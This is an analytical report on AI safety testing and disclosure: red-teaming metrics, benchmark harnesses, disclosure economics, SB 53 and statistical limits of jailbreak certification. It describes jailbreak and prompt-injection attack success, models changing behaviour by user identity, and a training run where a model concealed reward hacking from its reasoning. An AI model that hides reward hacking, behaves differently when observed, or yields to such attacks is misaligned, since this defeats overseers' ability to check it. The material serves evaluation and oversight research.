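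Gaikwad therefore proposes judging red-teaming on two axes. Search efficiency is how quickly and cheaply testers find faults within a stated threat model, and threat-model expansion is how quickly they identify kinds of harm nobody had catalogued. A developer could automate the search and pay people from more places to extend the list of harms. Expansion would be hard to score fairly, because testers could raise their total by splitting one kind of harm into several. A simpler part of the proposal is to publish each benchmark with a list of the languages, jurisdictions and settings it does and does not represent. For its chat assistant, Tarnwick could write, "We tested in English and German only."

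### Models that respond to who is asking

Safety researchers do much of the testing, and models may treat them differently from other users. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues studied this in *User awareness in frontier models*, published by the research group Transluce in August 2026. They gave models 280 user identities in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and invented members of the American public. In the main experiment, the identity appeared in places where Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, might normally contain it, such as an email address or a memory file.

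The questions were the same regardless of who seemed to be asking. For each identity, two Claude models were given, between them, about 100 items on each of four tasks: predicting their own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimating their chances of solving hard problems, grading an assistant's answers and responding to requests that might be harmful.

On average, the effects were small. With well-known AI people, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said than with the general public, and its estimated chance of solving hard problems was 1.5 points lower. Grades fell by 0.11 out of 10. Claude outright refused the two groups at similar average rates. Some individuals had much larger effects. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, confidence fell by 5 points, and Claude was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline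 requests as suspicious. For the linguist Emily Bender, suspicion rose by 14 points and substantive help fell by 13.

Askell's identity lowered the confidence of 22 of the 24 models that Zhong and colleagues compared, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. But the identities with the largest effects differed between models. In a full repeat on the Chinese model GLM-5.2, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky ranked first and Askell 45th.

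Reading the models' reasoning would have revealed little of this. In the main run, Claude mentioned a possible test in 1.5 percent of trials and the user's identity in 0.84 percent. Some older models mentioned the user's identity more often. GLM-4.6 did so in 64 percent of its reasoning traces, while the latest GPT and Claude models did so in under 3 percent.

Zhong and colleagues chose tasks and models that had shown an effect in a pilot, so their numbers do not indicate how common such effects are. Several pilot tasks that were more objective showed no effect. They also measured responses to fixed prompts, not performance on important work. The results still matter to readers of safety reports, because many evaluations use invented people and companies and so would miss behaviour that depends on a real name. A famous researcher who tests a model from a personal account may see behaviour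 that ordinary users don't. A developer can easily report which identities and accounts its testers used.

### How test conditions change a score

The software around a model can change its score far more than the user's name does. ARC-AGI-3 places a model in unfamiliar, game-like environments and leaves it to work out the rules. *Results*, a list from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, shows OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 100 percent in November 2026. That score came from a setup adapted for OpenAI's products. The model scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month.

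The difference is in the harness, which The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes as the software that determines a model's tools and what it remembers between requests. The standard harness gives every model the same basic interface and lets it carry forward notes it selects. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. Without these features, a model that has partly worked out a game may have to start its reasoning again. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that an earlier version scored 62.7 percent for $26,000 on the standard harness and 99.9 percent for $19,000 on the adapted one, so the higher score did not come from spending more.

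ARC Prize treats the two harnesses as measuring different things and labels the results separately. Comparing models requires the same conditions for each, while checking for a dangerous capability requires the highest score a determined user could reach. If ARC-AGI-3 had measured skill at making weapons, publishing only the 62.7 percent score would have badly understated the risk. Developers have a reason to quote the higher score for a skill they sell and the lower one for a dangerous capability. ARC Prize published both scores for GPT-6 Astra on launch day, whereas OpenAI's announcement relied on the 99.9 percent.

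### The costs of openness and secrecy

Publishing test questions can spoil them, because developers train models on text from the web and the questions and answers can end up in the training data. The next model may then recall an answer it could not have worked out. This contamination raises scores even if nobody means to cheat, and outsiders struggle to detect it because they can rarely search the training data.

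Details of a successful attack can also help attackers. Zhong and colleagues had to weigh this risk because their study identified people whose names made Claude more helpful with borderline requests. They published the names and transcripts, arguing that other researchers had already described impersonation attacks, that outright refusals had not fallen significantly and that none of the replies seemed truly harmful. They also thought developers needed the evidence to fix the problem.

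A developer that names a gap in its tests shows attackers where to look, even if it gives no attack details. If Tarnwick announces that it has not tested its chat assistant in Yoruba, someone may try harmful requests in Yoruba first. How much the announcement helps them depends on how hard the gap is to find. Gaikwad's experiment took about two hours on an ordinary computer. Secrecy about languages would therefore barely slow an attacker, but it could keep a Nigerian hospital from learning that it should run its own tests. Secrecy protects people better when finding the weakness takes rare skills or an unreleased model.

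| Kind of gap | What readers need to know | Main danger in revealing it |
|---|---|---|
| A risk nobody tested | Which risks the developer looked for | Attackers may turn to a danger that has no defence yet |
| Missing users | Which languages, countries and settings the tests covered | Small, since attackers can check for themselves |
| Too little elicitation | The harness, tools, time and number of attempts | Small, unless the report includes prompts that work |
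| The wrong measurement | Sample questions and the marking rules | The samples may end up in training data |
| Different behaviour under test | How often the model recognised a test, and what changed | Later models may learn which clues give a test away |

For most of these gaps, the developer can describe the test conditions without revealing much, but many reports leave them out or describe them in ways that readers cannot compare. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, found that no single broad protocol was used consistently across the leading models. Organisations differed in their threat models, their judges and the number of attempts they allowed. The number of attempts alone could lead two companies with equally safe models to publish opposite findings. An attack that works once in 100 tries has about a 10 percent chance of succeeding within ten attempts and a 95 percent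 chance within 300.

Keeping testers' names secret also makes a developer's claims harder to check. When Google released Gemini 3, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that it had not named its outside testers, who could otherwise have confirmed the basic facts immediately. Others can try to repeat a test, but they usually have less access than the developer and may face legal risks.

### Ways to disclose part of the evidence

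Private test sets let the owner of a benchmark publish scores while keeping the questions secret. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports the best scores only on private and semi-private sets, to limit contamination. It also gives evidence that people can solve the hidden questions. For ARC-AGI-2, a later version of the puzzle benchmark, between two and ten members of the public tried each task, and at least two solved it. The protection is weaker for commercial models, because testing one usually means sending the questions to the company's servers. Errors in a private set can also last longer, because fewer people can notice them. The owner can reduce this problem by publishing old questions after replacing them.

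For dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, developers could use a common reporting template. They would report the model version, the safeguards in place, the harness, the number of attempts, the judges and the scores of human experts on the same tasks. They would also list which users and risks the test left out, and what result would have changed their conclusion. They could report all of this without publishing the test questions. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) already has separate sections on elicitation, outside testing and evaluation awareness. A template would make such sections comparable between companies and make omissions easier to notice, although a developer could still complete every field for a weak test.

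The template should also cover how far the evidence applies to other versions of the model. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* relied mainly on evidence from Claude Opus 4, set conditions for applying the same argument to a later model, and concluded that Opus 4.1 met them.

A developer can also delay publishing its findings or releasing some of the model's abilities. Security researchers commonly withhold the details of a flaw until the affected system's owner has had time to fix it. Developers can similarly give selected testers early access to a new model's riskiest abilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly but to limit its strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first. These testers may find gaps before criminals do, although the developer chooses who they are.

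Developers can also give regulators a full report and the public a summary, as under the EU code. Officials can then ask questions about material that would be dangerous to publish. But the public has to rely on the officials' skill, and a summary may include a conclusion but omit the doubts about it. Regulators could help the public while revealing almost nothing to attackers by stating, for each omission, whether they have seen the missing material and agree with the reason for withholding it.

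### The cryptography findings

Anthropic and OpenAI have combined delayed disclosure with private reporting. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, they disclosed that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). They had first reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to make public and when.

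The companies told the public that the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and had always existed, but posed no immediate threat. The weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. The companies withheld the names of the algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

The case for withholding the methods is strong. A developer can often fix a chatbot on its own servers within days and then publish what went wrong, but nobody can fix the mathematics of an algorithm, so everyone who relies on it has to switch to another. Anthropic and OpenAI have sped up their own switch and still expect it to last into the first half of 2027. People who run computer systems already know enough to act, because the advice to adopt the post-quantum standards is the same whichever algorithm is weak.

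The companies' secrecy made checking harder. In July 2026, by contrast, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) publicly described attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), from a blog on cryptography, explains how outsiders can check such work. The HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can see whether it recovers keys. The AES result is a subtler improvement in speed. A computer-checked proof can help verify it, but experts still have to confirm that the theorem proved is the right one.

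In December the public had neither code nor a proof, but it had some confirmation from outside the companies. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, considered the discovery new and valid.

The public still lacked the details to judge how worried to be. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that the statement does not settle whether the weaknesses affect the mathematics behind bitcoin's signatures. It also describes two official notices from 2 December. In one, the US National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. In the other, it and two other agencies found no immediate and widespread threat. Both could be true if attacks were serious but difficult to carry out.

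Publishing the dates of discovery seems less dangerous than publishing the methods, and the companies gave no specific reason for withholding the dates. Without them, outsiders cannot check the companies' claim that they reported the weaknesses "promptly". The statement also includes no date or condition for releasing the rest. The companies could have promised to publish more once critical systems had switched, or to let independent cryptographers review the work privately before then.

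### Google's training error

Google had less reason for secrecy when it disclosed a training error in its October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon. In a small training run, it had accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking is when a model earns a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly.

In the passage that Cheng quotes from the report, words related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent during training, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26 percent more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run without visible reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed about the same, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

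The model still took shortcuts but mentioned them less in its reasoning. A developer who counted only those mentions would have reported an improvement.

Publishing this gave attackers very little, and other developers can now look for the same error in their own training. Google could also admit it fairly easily, because the run was not part of any production model. A company would find it harder to publish such numbers about a model it was about to sell, although its customers would need them more. Customers would also need the starting rate, since a 26 percent rise could take hacking from 1 percent of solutions to 1.26 percent, or from 50 percent to 63 percent.

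## Do duties to disclose lead developers to test more or less?

Google could publish its training error only because someone had measured it. A developer that never runs a test has no result to report, so a duty to publish results may reveal more bad results or may discourage the tests that would find them. Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s, mostly for ordinary consumer products. Their answers depend on what buyers can see and on what a company can do with a bad result.

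### Why buyers' suspicion might be enough

The case against a legal duty to disclose starts from the argument that sellers who cannot lie will reveal quality voluntarily. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, used the example of a box that could hold from zero to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may not lie, but may leave the label blank. If the seller writes "at least six", buyers conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by writing seven. If the label is blank, they assume that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the true number, even without any competitors.

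In what economists call unravelling, the seller with the best product discloses its quality first, buyers then think less of every seller who is still silent, and the next-best seller has to disclose too. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, got the same result for a salesperson who can conceal facts but not falsify them. The salesperson reveals everything because buyers assume the worst about anything left out. By this argument, AI law would need little more than a ban on false statements.

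The argument depends on many assumptions. Sellers must be able to prove their claims at no cost, and in Milgrom's model, buyers can tell when the salesperson is withholding something. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of later research, lists eight conditions, including that quality has a single, well-defined dimension and that buyers will pay for any improvement in it. AI safety has many dimensions, and buyers may not notice what a long report leaves out. According to the review, restaurants usually kept their hygiene reports private until regulators forced them to disclose them. All the companies in an industry can also prefer silence. Cigarette makers avoided discussing long-term harm, even if their own brand was less harmful, because the subject reduced demand for all cigarettes.

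For AI, the weakest assumption is that the seller knows the facts, as Grossman's seller knows how many apples he has. In 1985 Dye published a model in which some company managers have no information. Outsiders can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or knows nothing, so a manager with bad news can stay silent without giving it away. AI developers often lack information too, as Google did about Gemini 3.1 Pro's control over its written reasoning.

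People are also less suspicious than the theory requires. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin ran a laboratory game in which one player could reveal or withhold a fact that mattered to another. According to the summary in Public Citizen's *Study suggests consumers assume product quality may be higher than it is*, players disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and the recipients assumed the withheld facts were better than they were.

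Buyers' suspicion of developers that don't disclose risks does even less to encourage disclosure when the buyers are not the likely victims. If a criminal uses an AI model to attack a power grid, a law firm that pays for the same model to draft contracts suffers no more than its neighbours, and therefore has little reason to pay a developer less for not disclosing that risk. The catastrophic risks in SB 53 are mostly of this kind, so even very attentive customers would not make developers disclose them.

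### How a duty to publish can stop a test

Suppose Tarnwick is about to sell a new version of its model, and there is a 0.7 probability that the new version is safe. Buyers would pay 100 for a safe version and 20 for an unsafe one, and they can't see whether Tarnwick has run a test. If Tarnwick doesn't test the version, it sells for 76 (0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20).

If the law makes Tarnwick publish every result, buyers know that it hasn't tested if it publishes nothing. Testing would bring 100 seven times in ten and 20 the other three, which again averages 76. Tarnwick would pay for the test and gain nothing on average, so it doesn't test, however cheap the test is.

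If Tarnwick may withhold a bad result, its decision to test depends on what buyers expect. When buyers expect no testing, they pay 76 to a company that reports nothing. Tarnwick can then test in secret and get 100 by publishing a good result or 76 by hiding a bad one. That averages 92.80, so the test is worth running if it costs less than 16.80, and in that case buyers cannot go on believing that nobody tests. When buyers expect every company to test, they treat silence as a bad result and pay 20. Tarnwick then has to test to escape suspicion, and will pay up to 56 to do so.

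| Rule and expectation | Price if untested | Average price if tested | Most that a test is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarnwick must publish every result | 76 | 76 | 0 |
| It may withhold bad results, and buyers expect no testing | 76 | 92.80 | 16.80 |
| It may withhold bad results, and buyers expect testing | 20 | 76 | 56 |

When a test costs between 16.80 and 56, customers' expectations about whether developers will test are self-fulfilling. An industry could remain without testing simply because its customers have never expected it.

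Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, reached a similarly stark conclusion: "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose". A duty to disclose lets buyers believe that a silent company has not tested, whereas without one they would suspect it of hiding a bad result. Some developers might therefore welcome a duty to publish results that came without a duty to test. If a test costs 10, Tarnwick keeps 66 on average when buyers expect testing, but 76 under a mandatory disclosure law, because it can skip the test without arousing suspicion.

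Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, found that a duty to disclose has a milder effect, reducing testing but not ending it. In their model, buyers value the product differently, and a company that knows the risk can set a better price. The value of a test to the company is the company's average profit when it knows the harm, minus its profit when it knows only the average harm. This value is always positive, but when demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, it is exactly half of the test's value to society. Companies therefore skip some tests whose value to society exceeds their cost.

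Companies have two more reasons to test when they may withhold the results. A company that has tested can hide a bad result, and one that has not tested gets a lower price because buyers suspect it of hiding one. More companies therefore test than under a duty to disclose, and buyers learn of more good results, though bad results stay hidden. Polinsky and Shavell proved that either rule can leave society better off and found no simple way to tell which will.

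Their model leaves out repairs, which are the main reason AI developers test. Suppose Tarnwick can make an unsafe version safe for 20 and prove to buyers that it is safe. A bad result then leaves Tarnwick with 80 instead of 20. Bad results occur three times in ten, so the test is worth 18 even if Tarnwick must publish everything. The test is worth 12 if the repair costs 40, and nothing if it costs 80.

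The right to withhold does more damage when repairs are expensive. If buyers expect no testing, Tarnwick would make the repair that costs 20, because it would get 80, compared with 76 if it stayed silent. If the repair cost 40, it would sell the faulty version and say nothing. A duty to publish should therefore have little effect on whether developers look for faults that a filter or a small update can fix. It discourages them from looking for faults that would require retraining the model, which are also the faults they would leave in place if they could keep quiet.

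Lower testing costs would not remove the problem. In Herresthal's *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (2022), tests are free and a company may still stop early. Suppose a regulator will keep a drug on the market only if it is at least 90 percent likely to be safe, while the company would accept 50 percent. Both see every test result, and each inconclusive one slightly lowers their confidence that the drug is safe. At 90 percent, the company may stop testing, because another inconclusive result could lead the regulator to withdraw a drug the company still wants to sell. If the company could test in private, it would continue, and it would report clear proof of danger because it too would want the drug withdrawn. Both the company and the regulator would then be better off.

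If the company's standard were closer to the regulator's, the company would run all the tests anyway, and secrecy would only help it withhold inconvenient findings. So a public register of every test works best with developers who are nearly as cautious as the regulator. The register can backfire with a less cautious developer, although this assumes that the developer would still withdraw a product it knew to be dangerous. Herresthal also describes work by Dahm, González and Porteiro on medical trials, in which stricter monitoring of what firms report leads some of them to stop running trials. In that model, imperfect enforcement can be the best policy.

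### Requiring the test as well

If the law requires Tarnwick to test and publish the results, it can no longer protect itself by staying ignorant. It earns 76 on average, minus the cost of the test, and buyers know what they are getting. Polinsky and Shavell accept that a government that could regulate testing perfectly should also require disclosure, but they doubt that regulators know enough. They cite American safety rules that required bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one, and did not require them to test how long the cables lasted. Mattress makers had to test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke was poisonous.

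A legal list of AI tests would have similar gaps and would go out of date faster. Leaving the choice to developers also has a drawback. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, predict that when sellers choose what information to provide, simple pass-or-fail tests are likely to dominate. Customers can't tell from a pass whether the product barely passed. Dranove and Jin review research showing that when a law makes firms report one aspect of quality, they may improve that aspect and neglect the rest. A developer that must report on catastrophic risk could, for example, move testers away from everyday harms such as bad medical advice. No evidence yet shows that this has happened.

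The EU comes closer than California to requiring both testing and disclosure. It requires adversarial testing of the most capable models, so their developers cannot lawfully avoid discovering problems by not testing, though they can still test for the wrong things. California's SB 53 holds large developers only to their own frameworks, so each company chooses how strong its duty to test will be. That duty still has some value, because the company commits to tests before it knows the results and cannot quietly drop one when it begins to expect an embarrassing result. It can promise less in a later version of its framework, but SB 53 requires it to publish a justification for any material change.

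### False statements, redactions and lawyers

Unravelling works only if companies cannot lie, and SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose two developers each say they know of no serious danger in their model, but one is lying about a danger it found and the other never looked. A penalty for false statements applies to the first developer but may not apply to the second, which makes it more attractive not to look. The word "reasonable" gives a court some room to consider whether the second developer should have looked. Requiring every assurance to name the tests behind it would address the problem more directly.

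Redaction partly restores developers' right to withhold information. According to JD Supra's *California SB 53*, they may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe the nature of each redaction and keep the full text for five years. Readers can therefore see that something is missing, which is Milgrom's condition for healthy suspicion, but they cannot tell whether the missing material is a valuable method or a bad result.

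Suppose 100 companies have tested products like Tarnwick's, and 20 of them must redact the result to protect a genuine secret. Of those 20 companies, 14 have safe products. Another 24 companies have unsafe products and falsely claim to have a secret. Buyers then see 44 redacted reports, of which 14 are for safe products. Buyers cannot tell which, so they will pay about 45 for any of the 44 products. A company with an unsafe product gains 25 by redacting its result, while an honest company with a safe product and a real secret loses 55. The honest company would benefit most if a regulator or auditor read the full text and confirmed that the redaction was justified. The five-year rule makes this check possible but does not ensure that anyone does it.

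Lawyers can also keep a finding out of the report by making sure nobody writes it down. The models of compulsory disclosure assume that the state can sometimes discover what a company knows, and Polinsky and Shavell mention subpoenas and testimony under oath as ways to do so. A lawyer who expects such demands may advise engineers to report a worrying result by telephone, or not to run the test. If Tarnwick leaves no trace of a bad result, it can pass as a company that never tested and get 76 instead of 20. SB 53's duty to keep unredacted text does not help with unwritten findings. This is a prediction from the companies' incentives, not a measured effect.

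Liability rules could change these incentives more than publication rules. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Buyers then need not worry about the risk, and Polinsky and Shavell find that compulsory and voluntary disclosure therefore lead to the same amount of testing. The company tests to predict its own costs. If customers can prevent accidents by using the product carefully, the company even has a reason to publish bad news. Under negligence rules, a company that takes the required care pays nothing, and the original problem returns. Strict liability has these effects only if the company can afford to compensate everyone, which is doubtful for the catastrophes that SB 53 covers.

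### What has been measured

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives the fullest figures on what AI companies disclose. It scores thirteen developers out of 100, each on one flagship model. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies submitted their own reports and the index team prepared the other six, including those for Anthropic and xAI. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024, after rising by 21 points the year before. Changes in the criteria and in the companies assessed may explain part of the fall.

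IBM scored 95 on the transparency index, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, scored 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that xAI and Midjourney disclosed nothing about their training data, their models' risks or their steps to reduce them. Five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, scored in the middle. The index team suggests that big companies want to avoid the lowest ranks but have little to gain from being very open.

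If unravelling worked, companies would not stop at partial disclosure, because buyers would assume the worst about everything they left out. Unravelling may work better when the customers are other businesses. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the four developers that sell mainly to businesses scored about five times as many points as the other nine for transparency about how they built their models. This fits the theory, since business customers can ask questions before signing a contract. But four companies are a small group, and one as open as IBM raises the average a good deal. Stanford HAI attributes the differences to the priorities of individual companies, not to industry-wide incentives.

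The index does not show whether disclosure laws change how much developers test. It measures what companies reveal, so a developer could test a great deal and still get a low score. The team also finished scoring before October 2025, about three months before SB 53 took effect. The index is therefore useful as a record of how much companies disclosed before the law took effect.

SB 53's first year ends on 31 December 2026. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) assessed the law's text when it had just taken effect, before there was a year of reports to examine. It compared the text with ten principles of AI governance, found only partial or vague agreement, and concluded that the law provides "disclosure of intent" rather than verified compliance. In July, National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026) was still advising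 companies to work out whether the law applied to them.

The reports alone will not show how the law affects testing. Companies that used to keep results private may now publish them, so the number of published tests could rise even if developers run fewer. Google published its training error during the law's first year, so the law did not prevent that measurement, but outsiders cannot know which other tests a developer decided against. A better study would compare the staff time and outside testing behind each release before and after January 2026, and would include developers the law does not cover, since testing may change for other reasons.

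American aviation has a longer history of protecting people who report safety problems. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots, air traffic controllers and others, and removed the names before sharing them. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, unless the case involves a crime or an accident. The scheme has received well over a million reports. Because reporting is voluntary, the total does not show how common each mistake is. It also cannot be used to separate the scheme's effect on crashes from the effects of better aircraft and training. Pilots also learn of a mistake by making it, whereas AI developers must first decide to test for problems.

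A similar rule for AI could require Tarnwick to send every result to a regulator in confidence but let it choose what to publish. If buyers expected no testing, a test would still be worth 16.80 to Tarnwick, and the regulator would learn about the bad results. Whether Tarnwick tested would then depend on how the regulator responded. If the regulator banned every unsafe version, testing would bring in 70 on average, less than the 76 for an untested version, and Tarnwick would stop testing. If the regulator gave Tarnwick time to make a repair costing 40, testing would bring in 88.

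## Can adversarial testing support a certificate?

Suppose Tarnwick tests its chat assistant, finds no serious fault and asks a certifier to confirm that the assistant resists misuse. The certifier needs to judge every applicant by the same criteria, fixed in advance, and needs results that another tester could repeat. Red-teaming doesn't suit either need well, because it is open-ended and its findings depend on the testers' skill, time and budget. Two competent teams could attack the same assistant for a week and find different faults.

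Even a single team may get different results when it repeats a test. In *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) note that an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce a harmful response, is specific to the session in which testers measured it, so an auditor may be unable to reproduce it. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can refuse a request in one conversation and comply in the next. Srivastava and colleagues suggest repeating the test many times to get a stable figure. Repetition reduces the effect of randomness, but the figure still depends on which attacks the testers thought of.

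### What a clean test proves

If a system fails in a proportion p of uses, the probability that it passes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this probability is 5 percent. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p as about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

After 3,000 clean trials, Tarnwick's assistant could still fail in 0.1 percent of uses. If people use it ten million times a day, that is 10,000 daily failures. The true rate may be far lower, but 3,000 trials are too few to show it. To lower the bound to one failure a day, Tarnwick would need 30 million clean trials.

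Published tests of leading models are often much smaller. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic reported no successful attacks on its model Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Prompt injection hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page. By the 3/n rule, 129 clean scenarios are compatible with a failure rate of up to 2.3 percent. This limit applies only if the scenarios are a fair sample of what the model will encounter on the web.

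The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. If Tarnwick's 3,000 prompts are 100 requests reworded 30 times each, they may provide little more evidence than 100 independent trials, which would put the bound near 3 percent. Even if all 3,000 trials are independent, the bound rises from 0.1 to 0.125 percent if the person or program marking the replies misses one failure in five.

A certifier must also know how many times the company ran the test. A product that fails in 0.1 percent of uses has a 5 percent chance of getting through a run of 3,000 trials without a failure. If Tarnwick could run the whole test 14 times and submit its best result, it would have about an even chance of getting at least one such run. So the certifier has to run the test itself or see the results of every run.

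### When an attacker chooses the inputs

The 3/n bound limits the average failure rate over inputs like the ones tested. That is reasonable for ordinary users, whose requests a tester can sample, but attackers don't choose their inputs at random. Suppose one phrasing in a billion defeats Tarnwick's assistant. A random test of 3,000 phrasings would almost certainly miss it, and the average failure rate would be tiny. But anyone who found that phrasing could use it repeatedly and post it online.

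In one test, 6,000 attempts at prompt injection failed against a system. If they had been a random sample of future attacks, the upper bound on the attack success rate would have been 0.05 percent. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, still advised against using such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated approach might get through.

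Attackers can also try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With a p of 0.1 percent, an attacker has a 63 percent chance of success within 1,000 attempts and a 95 percent chance within 3,000. The same formula applies to the certifier's tests. A certifier who has made n attempts without a success cannot rule out that an attacker who makes n more of the same kind has a 95 percent chance of succeeding. A clean result from 3,000 attempts therefore offers little protection, since a program can easily make 3,000 more.

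In practice, the success rate rises more slowly with repeated attempts than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong attacks on that older model succeeded 4.7 percent of the time on one attempt, 33.6 percent within ten and 63 percent within 100. The formula would have predicted 38 percent within ten and 99 percent within 100. The gap is probably because some targets are much harder to attack than others. If attacks succeeded 9.4 percent of the time on half the targets and never on the other half, the average for one attempt would still be 4.7 percent, but the total would never exceed 50 percent, however many attempts were made. Certifiers should therefore measure the success rate at several numbers of attempts, because they can't reliably calculate it from the rate for one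 attempt.

### How defences hold up

Most tests of defences use a fixed set of prompts, which suits a certifier because anyone can rerun it. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) measures how much such tests overstate protection. It tests two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 300 harmful behaviours from HarmBench. Each model first faced one fixed prompt per behaviour, and then an automated attacker that could make up to ten attempts.

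On Qwen, the strongest defence kept attack success to 9.7 percent in the fixed test, but the repeated attacks raised it to 45.0 percent. Without any added defence, the rate rose from 34.0 to 74.3 percent. The repeated attacks raised the success rate by between 8 and 40 percentage points across both models and all the defences tested against them. On Llama, the fixed test also ranked two defences in the wrong order, so a buyer who relied on it could have picked the weaker one.

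Most of the increase on Qwen came from the extra attempts, and less came from reading the replies. When Bayoumi and colleagues hid the replies, the attacker still succeeded on 41 of 100 sampled behaviours against the strongest defence. A certifier can therefore learn a good deal by allowing more attempts, without hiring exceptionally inventive testers.

The choice of fixed test can matter just as much. Bayoumi and colleagues first tried two other well-known benchmarks but set them aside because models without added defences already refused almost everything, with attack success of 0.7 percent on one and 2.2 percent on the other. A certifier using either benchmark might have passed a model that repeated attacks could defeat on most of HarmBench.

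The strongest defence also increased refusals of harmless requests written to resemble harmful ones, from 9.6 to 19.6 percent on Qwen and from 8.0 to 25.6 percent on Llama. A product that refused everything would qualify for a certificate based on attack success alone, so the criteria also need a limit on false refusals.

These models are small, and their exact rates don't carry over to the leading ones. But the same pattern appears when attackers have more resources. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports attacks on twelve published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates close to zero. Attackers who adapted to each defence and used substantial resources succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. Human red-teamers succeeded in every scenario, including those where every fixed attack had failed.

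Leading developers have nonetheless made their models harder to attack. In December 2025 AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, reported that finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took 40 times as much expert time on one model as on another released six months earlier. A universal jailbreak is a technique that gets past a model's safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests. AISI also reported that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

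### Certifying the effort an attack takes

AISI's comparison suggests that a certifier could support a claim about how much effort a given kind of attack took, although no test can show that an assistant is immune to attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, measures this effort in dollars. FAR.AI built an automated toolkit from known types of attack and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models in July 2026. It counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as chemical weapons or hacking, and estimated how much an attacker using the toolkit would have to spend to find one.

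An attack that worked in every field tested cost $58 to develop for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no such universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its toolkit would probably cost more than $14,000.

A certifier could turn this into fixed criteria by naming the toolkit, the budget and the pass mark, so that another tester could repeat the test. The certificate would be most informative about products that failed, since a model that can be broken for $58 has a proven weakness, while one that passes has only resisted the attacks in the toolkit. FAR.AI describes its best result as "not a certificate of safety". For some models, it found that experts could increase the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. $14,000 is also a small sum for a government or a criminal gang.

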